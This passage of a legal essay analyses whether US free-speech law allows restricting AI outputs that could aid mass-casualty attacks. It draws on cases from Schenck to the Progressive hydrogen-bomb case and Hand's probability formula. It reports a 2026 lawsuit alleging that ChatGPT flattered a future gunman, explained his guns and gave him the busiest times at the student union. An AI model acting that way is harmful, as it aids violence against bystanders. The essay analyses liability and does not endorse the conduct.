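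Volokh argues that most of this speech is hard to regulate because it has dual uses. The report about the reservoir could help a poisoner, but it also helps residents decide whether to vote for the mayor. Whoever publishes it usually can't limit it to people who will use it well.

Section 842(p) and *Rice* deal with this by making liability depend on what the speaker intended. Volokh doubts that intent is a good way to separate protected from unprotected publications. If two people post the same bomb instructions, one to help terrorists and the other to show that bombs are too easy to make, the instructions are equally dangerous. Jurors can't see intentions, so they may infer them from an author's politics. An author with unpopular opinions and innocent motives would then have good reason to keep quiet.

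Volokh would instead protect crime-facilitating speech with significant lawful uses, with a few exceptions. The government could punish people who give information to a few listeners they know are likely criminals. It could punish publishing information with almost no lawful use, such as someone else's password. It could perhaps also restrict information that helps people cause extraordinarily serious harm, even if the information is also valuable. His examples are on the scale of nuclear attacks and plagues.

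The exception for extraordinary harm is the most useful one for restricting catastrophic outputs, because it doesn't require that the speaker have a guilty mind or that the information be worthless. But it covers less than the state laws on catastrophic risk. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would kill far fewer people than a plague. A step-by-step guide to making a pathogen more contagious seems to qualify for the exception, but most nerve agent recipes may not.

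The exception also has two drawbacks. Virologists need much of the same information to develop vaccines, so a broad rule might make the next natural epidemic worse. Volokh also worries that once courts allow an exception for plagues, officials will ask for one for truck bombs. A court might find the exception attractive, but none has adopted it, so governments can't rely on it yet.

In the 2024 article, Volokh says whether crime-facilitating outputs are protected is a "difficult and unresolved question", and he expects courts to treat AI companies much like other publishers. Companies might be liable for knowingly distributing such speech. Liability for carelessness is unlikely, because lower courts have been sceptical of it when a third party commits the violence. If the law required a purpose to help criminals, a company would be liable only if the responsible employees had that purpose.

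Chatbots don't fit easily into Volokh's scheme because they combine features of private advice and publication. A chatbot answers one person, who may have told it about a criminal plan, as they might tell an accomplice. But the company offers the same service to everyone and doesn't choose who receives which answer.

### Troop ships and the Pentagon Papers

The rules described so far punish people after they have spoken. A government worried about instructions for causing a pandemic would rather stop anyone from seeing them, but that would be a prior restraint, the type of speech restriction courts dislike most.

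*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) established the modern rule. Jay Near published a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused officials of protecting gangsters and blamed Jews for most of the city's crime. A state judge closed it down as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed him, five to four, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that the government could prevent some publications in wartime. His examples included the sailing dates of troop ships and the location of soldiers.

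That remark wasn't necessary to the decision, but lawyers have relied on it ever since, and it shows that true information can be dangerous enough to suppress. Its examples are narrow, though. A sailing date is useful mainly to an enemy and only until the ship arrives, whereas a weapon recipe can have peaceful uses and stays dangerous for decades, so a ban on it would have to be permanent.

Forty years later the government tried to use the exception. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department official, had leaked. The government got court orders that stopped the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing more for several days. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government hadn't justified the restraint.

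The six justices in the majority each wrote separately. Potter Stewart voted with the majority because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. William Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause an event like the loss of a troop ship. But he left open whether the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime.

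A nerve agent recipe could cause irreparable damage, but only if someone decides to use it and succeeds, so the damage would hardly be direct or immediate. The government could more easily justify a penalty imposed after the recipe is published. Justice Byron White voted for the newspapers but suggested that prosecutors might still be able to charge them under criminal statutes.

### The hydrogen bomb article

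Eight years after the Pentagon Papers, the government argued that a magazine article could help cause the kind of disaster that Brennan had mentioned.

Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons, had no security clearance and no secret documents. He toured weapons plants, interviewed scientists and read public sources, including encyclopedias, until he thought he understood how a hydrogen bomb worked. He then wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that official secrecy did more to shield the weapons industry from public debate than to keep people safe from bombs.

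Early in 1979 the magazine sent material from the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained secrets and offered to rewrite the sensitive parts. The editors refused, and the government sued in *United States v. Progressive*. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts nearly all information about the design of nuclear weapons and lets the government ask a court to block its disclosure. The government argued that this information was "born secret", so the restriction applied even to ideas Morland had worked out himself.

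Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort and only a handful of countries had managed it. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized country develop one faster, and he saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Unlike the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, the article described a working weapon. The Atomic Energy Act also authorised an order against publication, while no statute had done so for the Pentagon Papers.

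Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A higher court could lift a mistaken order, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. In effect, he let the gravity of the danger make up for its low probability, much as the Supreme Court had done with communist revolution in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

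His reasoning about irreversible error is sensible but incomplete, because he never estimated how much the article raised the chance of nuclear war. By his own account, a country would have needed a large industry as well as the article to build a bomb, and it would then have had to use the bomb. Almost any information about nuclear weapons could fail a test based only on whether the worst imaginable result would be irreversible.

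The secrecy also made it hard for the magazine to defend itself. The government filed much of its evidence under seal, and the editors couldn't read parts of their own case because they had refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could say.

The government's case began to weaken when a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who was angry about the lawsuit, worked out much of the design himself and explained it in a letter to a senator, with copies to several newspapers. On September 16, 1979, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin paper, printed the letter. The government dropped the case the next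 day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

The order had lasted about six months. No appeals court ruled on it, so it has little value as a precedent. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb. Critics of government control can fairly say that the government exaggerated the danger and that its lawsuit drew attention to the information it was meant to hide, but one harmless publication doesn't prove that the next one will be harmless. Information was also never the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, so the case is a poor test of what happens when information is the main obstacle.

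An order against an AI company would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the company can stop its model from answering a question for all of its customers at once. Warren could restrain the magazine but not everyone who had read the same encyclopedias. But if other companies' models, or models that people had already downloaded, gave the same answer, the order would run into the same problem that ended the *Progressive* case.

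The Atomic Energy Act is still in force. Morland pieced together scattered public facts, which a language model does easily. Under the government's reading of the Act, a model that derived a bomb design from published physics could therefore be producing restricted information. Congress has passed no equally broad secrecy law for biology or chemistry.

### Expert help for terrorist groups

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave the government more power to restrict speech. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group in California, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. A federal statute forbids giving "material support", which includes training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist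 organisations.

The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The Court disagreed, because whether the teachers broke the law depended on what they said. It applied a more demanding standard, but the government still won, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help could free the group's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate, and that the group might use negotiations to buy time. He gave considerable weight to Congress's and the State Department's conclusions about the danger, and did not require proof that this particular teaching would lead to an attack.

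The statute that lets the government ban lessons in petitioning the United Nations applies only when the speaker works with a listed foreign group or under its direction, and knows about the listing or the group's terrorism. The teachers remained free to publish the same lessons for everyone, and Roberts stressed that the Court was not deciding whether Congress could restrict independent speech or support for domestic groups. A ban on what a model may tell the general public, such as how to make nerve agents, would restrict the kind of speech that the statute left alone.

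The decision matters more for a company that knows who its customers are. An AI company could be prosecuted for knowingly letting a listed group use its model, whether to plan a missile programme or to draft letters to the United Nations. The government wouldn't have to prove that the company wanted to help terrorists. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that the speakers knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

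### What ChatGPT allegedly told a gunman

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded several other people. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student who had used ChatGPT for months. Vandana Joshi, the widow of victim Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) relies on records of Ikner's ChatGPT conversations that Florida police obtained.

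According to the *Complaint*, Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely, depressed and bullied, and discussed Hitler, terrorism and earlier school shootings with it. ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist, but gave him a suicide hotline only twice in response to many questions about suicide. It identified two guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how to use them. When he asked how many victims a school shooting needs to make national news, it gave him figures and added that the deaths of children attract more attention. It also told him that the student union was busiest on weekdays between 11:30 and 1:30. On the day of the attack, which began just before noon, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university and then what would happen to the shooter.

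OpenAI denies responsibility. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports a spokesman's statement that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Navaroli says the company is claiming speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker". Joshi has replied that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct. No ruling on that defence has been reported.

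Incitement doesn't fit these facts well, though for a different reason than with a nerve agent recipe. If ChatGPT explained the shotgun minutes before the attack, as the *Complaint* alleges, the violence was imminent. But in the answers Joshi quotes, ChatGPT described how the press and the courts respond to shootings and didn't tell Ikner to commit one.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI aided and abetted the FSU shooting. Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, so he says ChatGPT would be facing a murder charge if it were a person, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. But even a person wouldn't be guilty just for helping, because Florida juries have to find that an accomplice consciously intended the crime. A shop assistant who explains a gun's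 safety catch isn't a murderer unless he wants the customer to kill somebody. If OpenAI's employees never saw the conversations, they couldn't have had that intention.

Joshi's lawyers would do better to argue that OpenAI was careless, and they can cite a precedent from the appeals court that covers Florida. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1992), a man advertised himself as a "gun for hire" in a magazine for mercenaries, and a reader hired him to kill a business partner. The victim's sons sued the magazine and won more than $4 million. The court held that the First Amendment allows liability for negligence if the advertisement itself makes a serious danger to the public obvious, but that publishers have no duty to investigate advertisements that look innocent.

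Most of ChatGPT's answers look innocent on their own. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) calls them neutral information, given in reply to questions that didn't obviously reveal a plan to kill. A student might ask when the student union is busy because he wants a quiet lunch. Joshi argues that anybody who had read all the conversations together would have seen what was coming. Her argument is strongest for the last day, when the user, who had already uploaded pictures of the guns, asked about a shooting at his own university. But *Braun* involved a single paid advertisement, which the magazine could have read before printing it. A court would have to extend the decision to cover months of unread conversations.

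The answers may also have made little difference. Ikner was a student at the university and could see when the union was busy. The shotgun that ChatGPT had allegedly taught him to use failed to fire, so he used a handgun. But ChatGPT's flattery may have encouraged him, as Joshi alleges, and that effect is harder to disprove or measure.

### Blaming the design instead of the words

Several of the claims attack ChatGPT as a badly designed product, which avoids the question of whether its answers were lawful speech. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Madison Askins, a bystander the gunman wounded, lists ChatGPT's flattering personality and its memory of earlier conversations as design choices. She says OpenAI should have built it to detect danger across conversations and alert a human.

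Courts have mostly refused to apply product liability law to the content of books, games and songs. Tone begins with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. In a later case, a family blamed their daughter's suicide on a Netflix series and the algorithm that recommended it. The judge answered that there would be no claim without the series' content.

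*Winter* is a weaker precedent for OpenAI than this suggests. The court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. ChatGPT is software, but it mostly delivers ideas. The mushroom hunters sued over false information, whereas most of what ChatGPT told Ikner was apparently true.

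Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts should treat a claim as content-based if the alleged harm comes entirely from what a chatbot said, even if lawyers call it a design defect claim. Lyons would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which such claims would rarely survive. Lyons relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected a church from an emotional distress claim over its picketing of a soldier's funeral.

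That is persuasive on the complaint that ChatGPT explained a shotgun, but less so on the complaint that nobody read the conversations, as with the design claims in *Garcia*. Even if ChatGPT had refused every one of Ikner's questions, Joshi and Askins could still say that OpenAI had seen warning signs and failed to act, and a judge could decide that claim without asking whether any answer was dangerous. They would then have to overcome ordinary negligence law, under which people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. OpenAI says it had no duty to warn anybody.

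OpenAI may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Joshi expects this defence but argues that the law doesn't apply because OpenAI's own product wrote the answers. Volokh agrees, although he favours First Amendment protection for outputs. A company would struggle to argue both that its model's answers are its own speech and that somebody else wrote them.

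### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI

Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, accusing them of putting profits ahead of safety. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) describes this as the first such suit by a state. The only reported ruling came in September, when a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

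On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, saying that OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology, according to Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He wants the court to bar the company from developing models without third-party guardrails or offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

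If outputs are protected speech, the rule in *Near* is an obstacle to this request. An order that stopped a new model would block millions of harmless answers before any court had decided that OpenAI broke the law. The government failed to justify a much narrower order against the *New York Times*, and Warren's order covered only the technical parts of a single article. Two murders, though terrible, are not the kind of harm Brennan or Warren had in mind. An order to let outsiders inspect the company's safeguards would be easier to defend, because the company could comply without suppressing any particular message.

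Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier also wants a new law that would make companies pay heavy fines and compensate victims if their chatbots "participate in criminal activity". If "participate" means that the company intended the crime, the law will almost never apply, but if it is enough that a criminal used the answer, chatbots will probably stop giving hunters and sport shooters accurate explanations of how a shotgun works.

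## How much weight severity should carry

Many people who would let ChatGPT explain shotguns to hunters would still want the government to stop it from explaining nerve agents, because a nerve agent could kill far more people at once. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some outputs could contribute to mass death.
2. Nobody can undo mass death or compensate for it.
3. The graver a harm is, the less probable it has to be before the government may restrict speech to prevent it.
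4. So constitutional protection should give way sooner for these outputs than for others.

The argument's first step, that a language model's output could contribute to mass death, is true but weak, since a chemistry textbook could too. What matters is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people could get elsewhere. Current models probably provide some, though nobody can say how much.

### Deaths that nobody can pay for

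The threat of having to pay damages stops working when a harm is large enough. That is a better reason to treat mass death differently than its irreversibility, because a single murder can't be undone either. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, a million deaths come to $13 trillion, more than a third of what the American economy produces in a year. A company that could pay at most $50 billion has the same financial reason to avoid killing 4,000 people as a million. For very large harms, then, the law has to rely more on rules that apply before any harm occurs.

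Governments also tend to learn from disasters. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and reformed banking only after the financial crisis. They think acting after a disaster may be too late with misaligned AI. Salib also wants limits that take effect well before an output could cause irreparable harm.

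This argument is persuasive for an engineered epidemic, which might spread too far for anyone to contain. It is less persuasive for an attack at the lower end of SB 53's definition. After the Tokyo subway attack, Japan could not undo the deaths, but it could learn from the attack, and about a month later it banned the making and possession of sarin.

### From leaflets to witches

The claim that graver harms justify restricting speech at a lower probability has a long legal history, beginning with a case in which the danger was very small. In 1917 the Socialist Party in Philadelphia printed about 15,000 leaflets against conscription and mailed them to drafted men. The leaflet called conscription despotism but openly proposed only peaceful steps, such as petitioning for repeal. A jury convicted Charles Schenck, the party's general secretary, of conspiring to obstruct recruitment.

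In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, conceded that in ordinary times Schenck would have been within his rights. But he thought the government could punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may prevent. Whether words create such a danger, he wrote, is "a question of proximity and degree". Prosecutors didn't have to show that the leaflet had kept anyone out of the army.

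The Court upheld Schenck's conviction, even though "clear and present danger" sounds like a demanding test. Holmes applied it more strictly later that year in *Abrams v. United States*, where he dissented from the conviction of five people over what he called "a silly leaflet by an unknown man". Kendrick (2019), in *On "Clear and Present Danger"*, attributes the change partly to encouragement from Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor.

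Holmes hadn't explained how serious a danger had to be. Justice Louis Brandeis tried to do so in *Whitney v. California* (1927), the case of a woman who had helped set up a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis wrote that fear of serious injury alone can't justify suppressing speech: "Men feared witches and burnt women." The government needs reasonable grounds to believe that the harm is both serious and imminent. He gave the example of a society that teaches walkers they have a moral right to cross other people's unfenced wasteland. A state may punish trespass, but it couldn't make joining the society a felony, even if a trespass was about to happen.

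Brandeis, then, treated severity as a condition the government had to meet. Severity did not make up for a harm being unlikely or far off, so his opinion does not support the third step of the argument.

Brandeis's reason for requiring imminence doesn't apply well to instructions for making weapons. He wrote that if there is time for discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". That makes sense for a political doctrine, which people can argue against, but argument can't stop correct weapon instructions from working.

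### Learned Hand's formula

In 1948 a federal grand jury indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act. It charged them with conspiring to organise a party that taught and advocated an uprising, not with planning one. A jury found them guilty, and all but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Their appeal came before Learned Hand, the chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Dennis v. United States*, Hand faced a dilemma because he had to apply the "clear and present danger" test, but the government had presented no evidence that a revolution was close. In *United States v. Dennis* (1950), he restated the test so that judges must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies restricting speech as much as necessary to avoid the danger.

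Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" where others had written "remoteness". He reasoned that if two disasters are equally probable, it would be irrational to prevent the one due tomorrow and ignore the one due in ten years, unless we are indifferent to "those who come after us". Delay matters only because something may prevent the harm in the meantime and because long-range predictions are less reliable. This is a good argument, and it helps the case for restricting a recipe that might take an attacker two years to use.

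Kendrick points out that Hand had used the same reasoning in 1947 to define negligence, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the loss it prevents multiplied by the chance of that loss. Applied to speech, the rule is:

restrict if (reduction in probability) × (size of the harm) > (cost of the lost speech)

Suppose the speech lost to a restriction is as bad as a hundred deaths. The restriction is justified if it prevents a one in ten chance of a thousand deaths, or a one in ten thousand chance of a million deaths. The necessary probability falls in exact proportion as the harm grows, which makes the third step of the argument precise. But under the formula, a million deaths are exactly a million times as bad as one, so anyone who wants to give catastrophes more weight needs a further reason, such as that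 damages fail to deter them.

### How the Supreme Court used it

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, adopted Hand's formula. He described the overthrow of the government as about the gravest harm possible, because a society that can't prevent it can't protect anything else.

Vinson then refused to consider whether a Communist revolution had any chance of succeeding. Even a doomed attempt, he wrote, would do enough damage to justify Congress in preventing it. That may be true, but a doomed attempt would do much less harm than a successful revolution. Vinson combined the gravity of a successful revolution with the probability of an attempt. A regulator would make the same mistake by multiplying the deaths in a pandemic by the chance that someone asks a chatbot about viruses.

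Justice William Douglas dissented, noting that the defendants had taught from four books, by authors such as Marx and Stalin, that anyone could still legally borrow from a library. The trial record contained no evidence about how many Communists held important positions. Douglas thought the party's leaders were "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" with no chance of success, and that the government should have to offer "plain and objective proof" of imminent danger.

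But Douglas, one of the two justices who voted to free the Communists, also wrote that he would not have protected them if they had been teaching sabotage, the planting of bombs or street warfare. He had in mind revolutionaries training their followers, so his remark doesn't directly cover a chatbot that answers anyone's question. It does suggest that the dangers of doctrine and of instruction need different treatment.

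### Why courts moved to fixed thresholds

Prosecutors charged more than a hundred other Communists after *Dennis*. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Court required proof that a defendant had advocated specific illegal conduct rather than a general doctrine of revolution. According to *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action*, a textbook chapter, the Court mentioned neither "clear and present danger" nor Vinson's version of it. In 1969, *Brandenburg* replaced Vinson's formula with fixed conditions of intent, imminence and likelihood, so the gravity of a harm could no longer make up for a tiny probability.

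Masur (2007) defends this change in *Probability Thresholds*. Masur argues that in disputes between free speech and national security, the Supreme Court has set a minimum probability below which a threat doesn't count at all. Scholars and lower courts have usually assumed that these disputes call for weighing harms against benefits. One reason for a minimum is that the government usually knows more about a threat than the speaker or the judge does, and is also the party that wants to censor. Another is that judges, like other non-experts in risk, tend to overestimate dangers that are very unlikely but frightening.

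*Dennis* is good evidence for both. But Masur's first reason applies less well to language models, because companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do. The government may still know more about who is planning an attack.

The minimum is also less firm than Masur suggests. Three years after the article appeared, the Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* let the government ban lessons for terrorist groups without proof that the lessons would lead to an attack.

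### Five deaths a year, or one every twenty years

Some invented numbers show what is at stake in the choice between a formula and a minimum. Suppose that a certain kind of attack would kill one million people, and that without language models its probability is 1 in 10,000 each year. Models raise that probability by a tenth, which adds 1 in 100,000. A rule restricting their answers removes half of the increase, or 1 in 200,000. Multiplying by a million deaths gives the benefit of the rule:

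1,000,000 × 1/200,000 = 5 expected deaths averted each year

Now suppose models raise the probability by only a hundredth as much. The rule then lowers the probability by 1 in 20,000,000 and averts 0.05 expected deaths a year, or one every twenty years. Governments often impose modest burdens to save five lives a year, but far fewer people would accept a broad restriction on chemistry and biology to save one life every twenty years.

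Nobody could tell these two worlds apart by waiting for attacks. The yearly probability of an attack is 1.1 in 10,000 in the first and 1.001 in 10,000 in the second. Either world has about a 99 percent chance of going a century without an attack. Reliably distinguishing the two rates would take roughly four million years of records.

Experiments haven't settled it either. The results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were consistent with anything from models somewhat lowering a beginner's chances to more than doubling them. If the same range applied to an attacker's chances, increases of a tenth and a thousandth would both fall well inside it. Larger trials could narrow the range, but probably not enough to distinguish a thousandth from zero. They also wouldn't help much in estimating the original 1 in 10,000, which depends on how many people want to kill a million others.

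A judge using Hand's formula would therefore have to guess, and a frightened judge would probably guess high. If people overestimate such risks by a factor of a hundred, a rule that saves one life every twenty years would seem to save five a year. That supports Masur's minimum. But a reduction of 1 in 200,000 would fall below almost any minimum a court might choose, so the court would reject the rule even if it really did save five lives a year.

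Courts could require solid evidence that a model gives practical help beyond what other sources offer, rather than evidence that an attack is likely. Experiments can measure such help, at least when it is large. This standard would exclude most frightening stories about chatbots while still allowing action against rare disasters.

### When the loss has no limit

Some people fear outputs that could help cause human extinction. If the formula counts extinction as an infinite loss, any reduction in its probability, however small, outweighs any amount of speech. The government could then justify banning all teaching of biology because the ban might reduce the risk by one in a trillion. An opponent could reply that the ban might raise the risk by the same amount, because the world would have fewer vaccine researchers. Both sides would then be claiming to prevent an infinite expected loss, and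 the formula couldn't be used to choose between them.

Very large finite numbers create nearly the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 expected lives, which would justify almost any censorship.

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens to torture an astronomical number of people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe it, but the stranger can always threaten a harm large enough to outweigh your disbelief. In an online comment, the philosopher Richard Chappell describes one response, which is to treat astronomical stakes as a sign that the probability is proportionately negligible. He finds the stakes in preventing extinction much more credible than the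 mugger's.

That response looks reasonable for magic but would be reckless for epidemics, because influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Courts could avoid most of the difficulty by considering only harms for which someone can describe the causes and give evidence about the probability. An attack that kills a million people may meet that standard, but a one in a trillion change in the risk of extinction doesn't.

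### Better safe than sorry

Supporters of restriction may answer that a government shouldn't have to wait for good estimates. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should guard against possible harms even if their causes are unclear. In *Precaution or Causation?*, Himebaugh traces this principle to environmental law in the 1970s.

The law professor Frederick Schauer (2009) explains in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* that the principle matters for speech because many free speech disputes are about whether the speech causes harm. For example, people disagree about whether publishing bomb instructions makes bombings more likely at all. In other cases the harm is clear and the dispute is over whether the law may step in, as when someone burns a cross next to a Black family's home to frighten them.

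American courts have mostly resolved such doubts in favour of the speaker. When California restricted the sale of violent video games to children, it relied on studies that linked the games to aggression but didn't prove that the games caused it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck the law down and said that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", which is nearly the opposite of precaution. But a mistake about video games could at worst have made some teenagers more aggressive, so the decision doesn't settle who should bear the risk when a mistake might kill a million people.

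The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Problems with Precaution* argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, is either arbitrary or incoherent. A model's answer about a virus might help a terrorist, but a refusal might delay a vaccine, so regulators who must guard against every possible disaster would have to forbid both. Himebaugh, who writes for a group that campaigns against regulation, adds that the principle doesn't specify which values to protect. To apply it, a government has to decide which disaster is more likely or worse, so it still has to estimate the probabilities it had hoped to avoid estimating.

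### Do governments exaggerate?

Governments have often overstated dangers, as they did with the Communist Party and probably with the hydrogen bomb article. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* describes how leaders commonly stress a possible danger without saying how probable it is. It compares this to warning people on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanches. Cato is a libertarian think tank and tends to distrust government, but the technique it describes is familiar.

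Sincere officials can also be wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements of uncertainty by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds that they were overconfident. A court that simply trusts an official's estimate of a catastrophic risk is therefore relying on a kind of judgement that officials are bad at making.

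But overconfidence can lead officials to dismiss real dangers as well as invent them, and Cato's analysis notes that reactions to new threats are often slow. The record of exaggeration therefore justifies demanding evidence from outside the government, but not ignoring severity. Some of that evidence exists for language models, since companies have warned about products they want to sell, although they may also benefit from making those products sound powerful.

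### Knowledge that protects people

Dangerous information can also save lives. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of the papers. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it recommended publishing both, partly because knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The specialists on the board had the full text of the Dutch paper and still split 12 to 6 over publishing it.

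With these invented numbers, a tiny share of the answers a rule blocks can cancel its benefit. Suppose the rule that averts five expected deaths a year also blocks ten million legitimate answers a year. If one in two million of those answers would have saved a life, the rule saves nobody on balance. If the rule averts only 0.05 deaths a year, one in 200 million is enough. Answers about medicines or poisoning could easily save lives that often.

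Supporters of restriction can reply that doctors and virologists have other sources, and that a company can give vetted users more access. Other sources make the rule less of a burden on professionals, but some attackers could use them too, which tends to make the rule less effective. The rule helps most when professionals have a source that attackers can't use.

The severity of a possible disaster doesn't justify a rule that fails to keep the information from attackers. If another company's model gives the same recipe, the rule might remove a twentieth of the increase in probability instead of half, and so avert an average of half a death a year instead of five, even though the possible disaster is just as large.

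Still, secrecy can help even when others could discover the same fact. Mark and Scher describe how, in 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured it too, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing the measurement might have exposed their error. But the physicists in the United States chose to stay silent without a court order, and they had to keep the secret for only a few years.

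### Speakers who can't know the answer in advance

If judges weigh gravity against probability in each case, nobody knows beforehand what is legal, and that chills lawful speech. Hand had made a similar complaint about Holmes's test. Kendrick quotes a 1921 letter to Chafee in which Hand worried that the test gave ordinary trial judges too much latitude and that even the Supreme Court was not immune to the "herd instinct". He preferred a rule that was "hard, conventional, difficult to evade". Kendrick warns against reading Hand's own formula as a personal endorsement, because when he wrote it thirty years later he was bound by the Court's precedents.

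Vinson answered in *Dennis* that people who intend to overthrow the government can't complain about an unclear boundary. An AI company could, because it doesn't intend anyone to use a nerve agent and would have to guess which chemistry answers a judge might later find too dangerous.

A legislature can avoid much of this by weighing once and writing down the result, for instance as a list of substances. Companies would then know what they are forbidden to explain, and judges would only have to decide whether the list was justified. Hand also thought that legislatures should ordinarily make the choices between conflicting interests. But a list can't cover every new weapon, and attackers may learn from it what to look for.

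### Where severity enters a First Amendment case

A judge can't use the severity of a harm to decide whether something is speech. A recipe for nerve gas communicates instructions, just as a recipe for soup does. Severity is also irrelevant to Salib's argument, which is about who is speaking.

Severity could help decide which test applies. Douglas would have put lessons in terror in a category of their own, "along with obscenity", and Volokh's possible exception for extraordinarily serious harms would work similarly. Kendrick suggests that courts could develop a separate standard for instructions, because courts that apply *Brandenburg* to them get odd results. Some have upheld convictions for teaching tax fraud by finding that the fraud was "imminent", which would mean before the end of the tax season. Green (2019), in *Digitizing Brandenburg*, would keep the word "imminent" but define it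 by how close the causal link between speech and violence is, even if much time passes between them. Under that definition, a complete recipe might meet the imminence requirement when a general chemistry lesson would not.

But the Supreme Court doesn't want judges to create categories of unprotected speech by weighing. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the case about depictions of animal cruelty, the government proposed that speech should lose protection if its social costs exceed its value. The Court called that idea "startling and dangerous". It objected to the weighing itself, which Hand's formula also relies on, so the government wouldn't answer the objection by arguing that *Stevens* concerned ordinary harms.

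A judge can most easily take severity into account when applying an existing test. But under strict scrutiny, once the government's interest is compelling, greater severity adds little. Preventing a thousand deaths and preventing a million are both compelling interests, and in either case the government must still meet the rest of the test. A judge might privately tolerate a wider buffer zone when a million lives are at risk, but the test doesn't openly provide for that.

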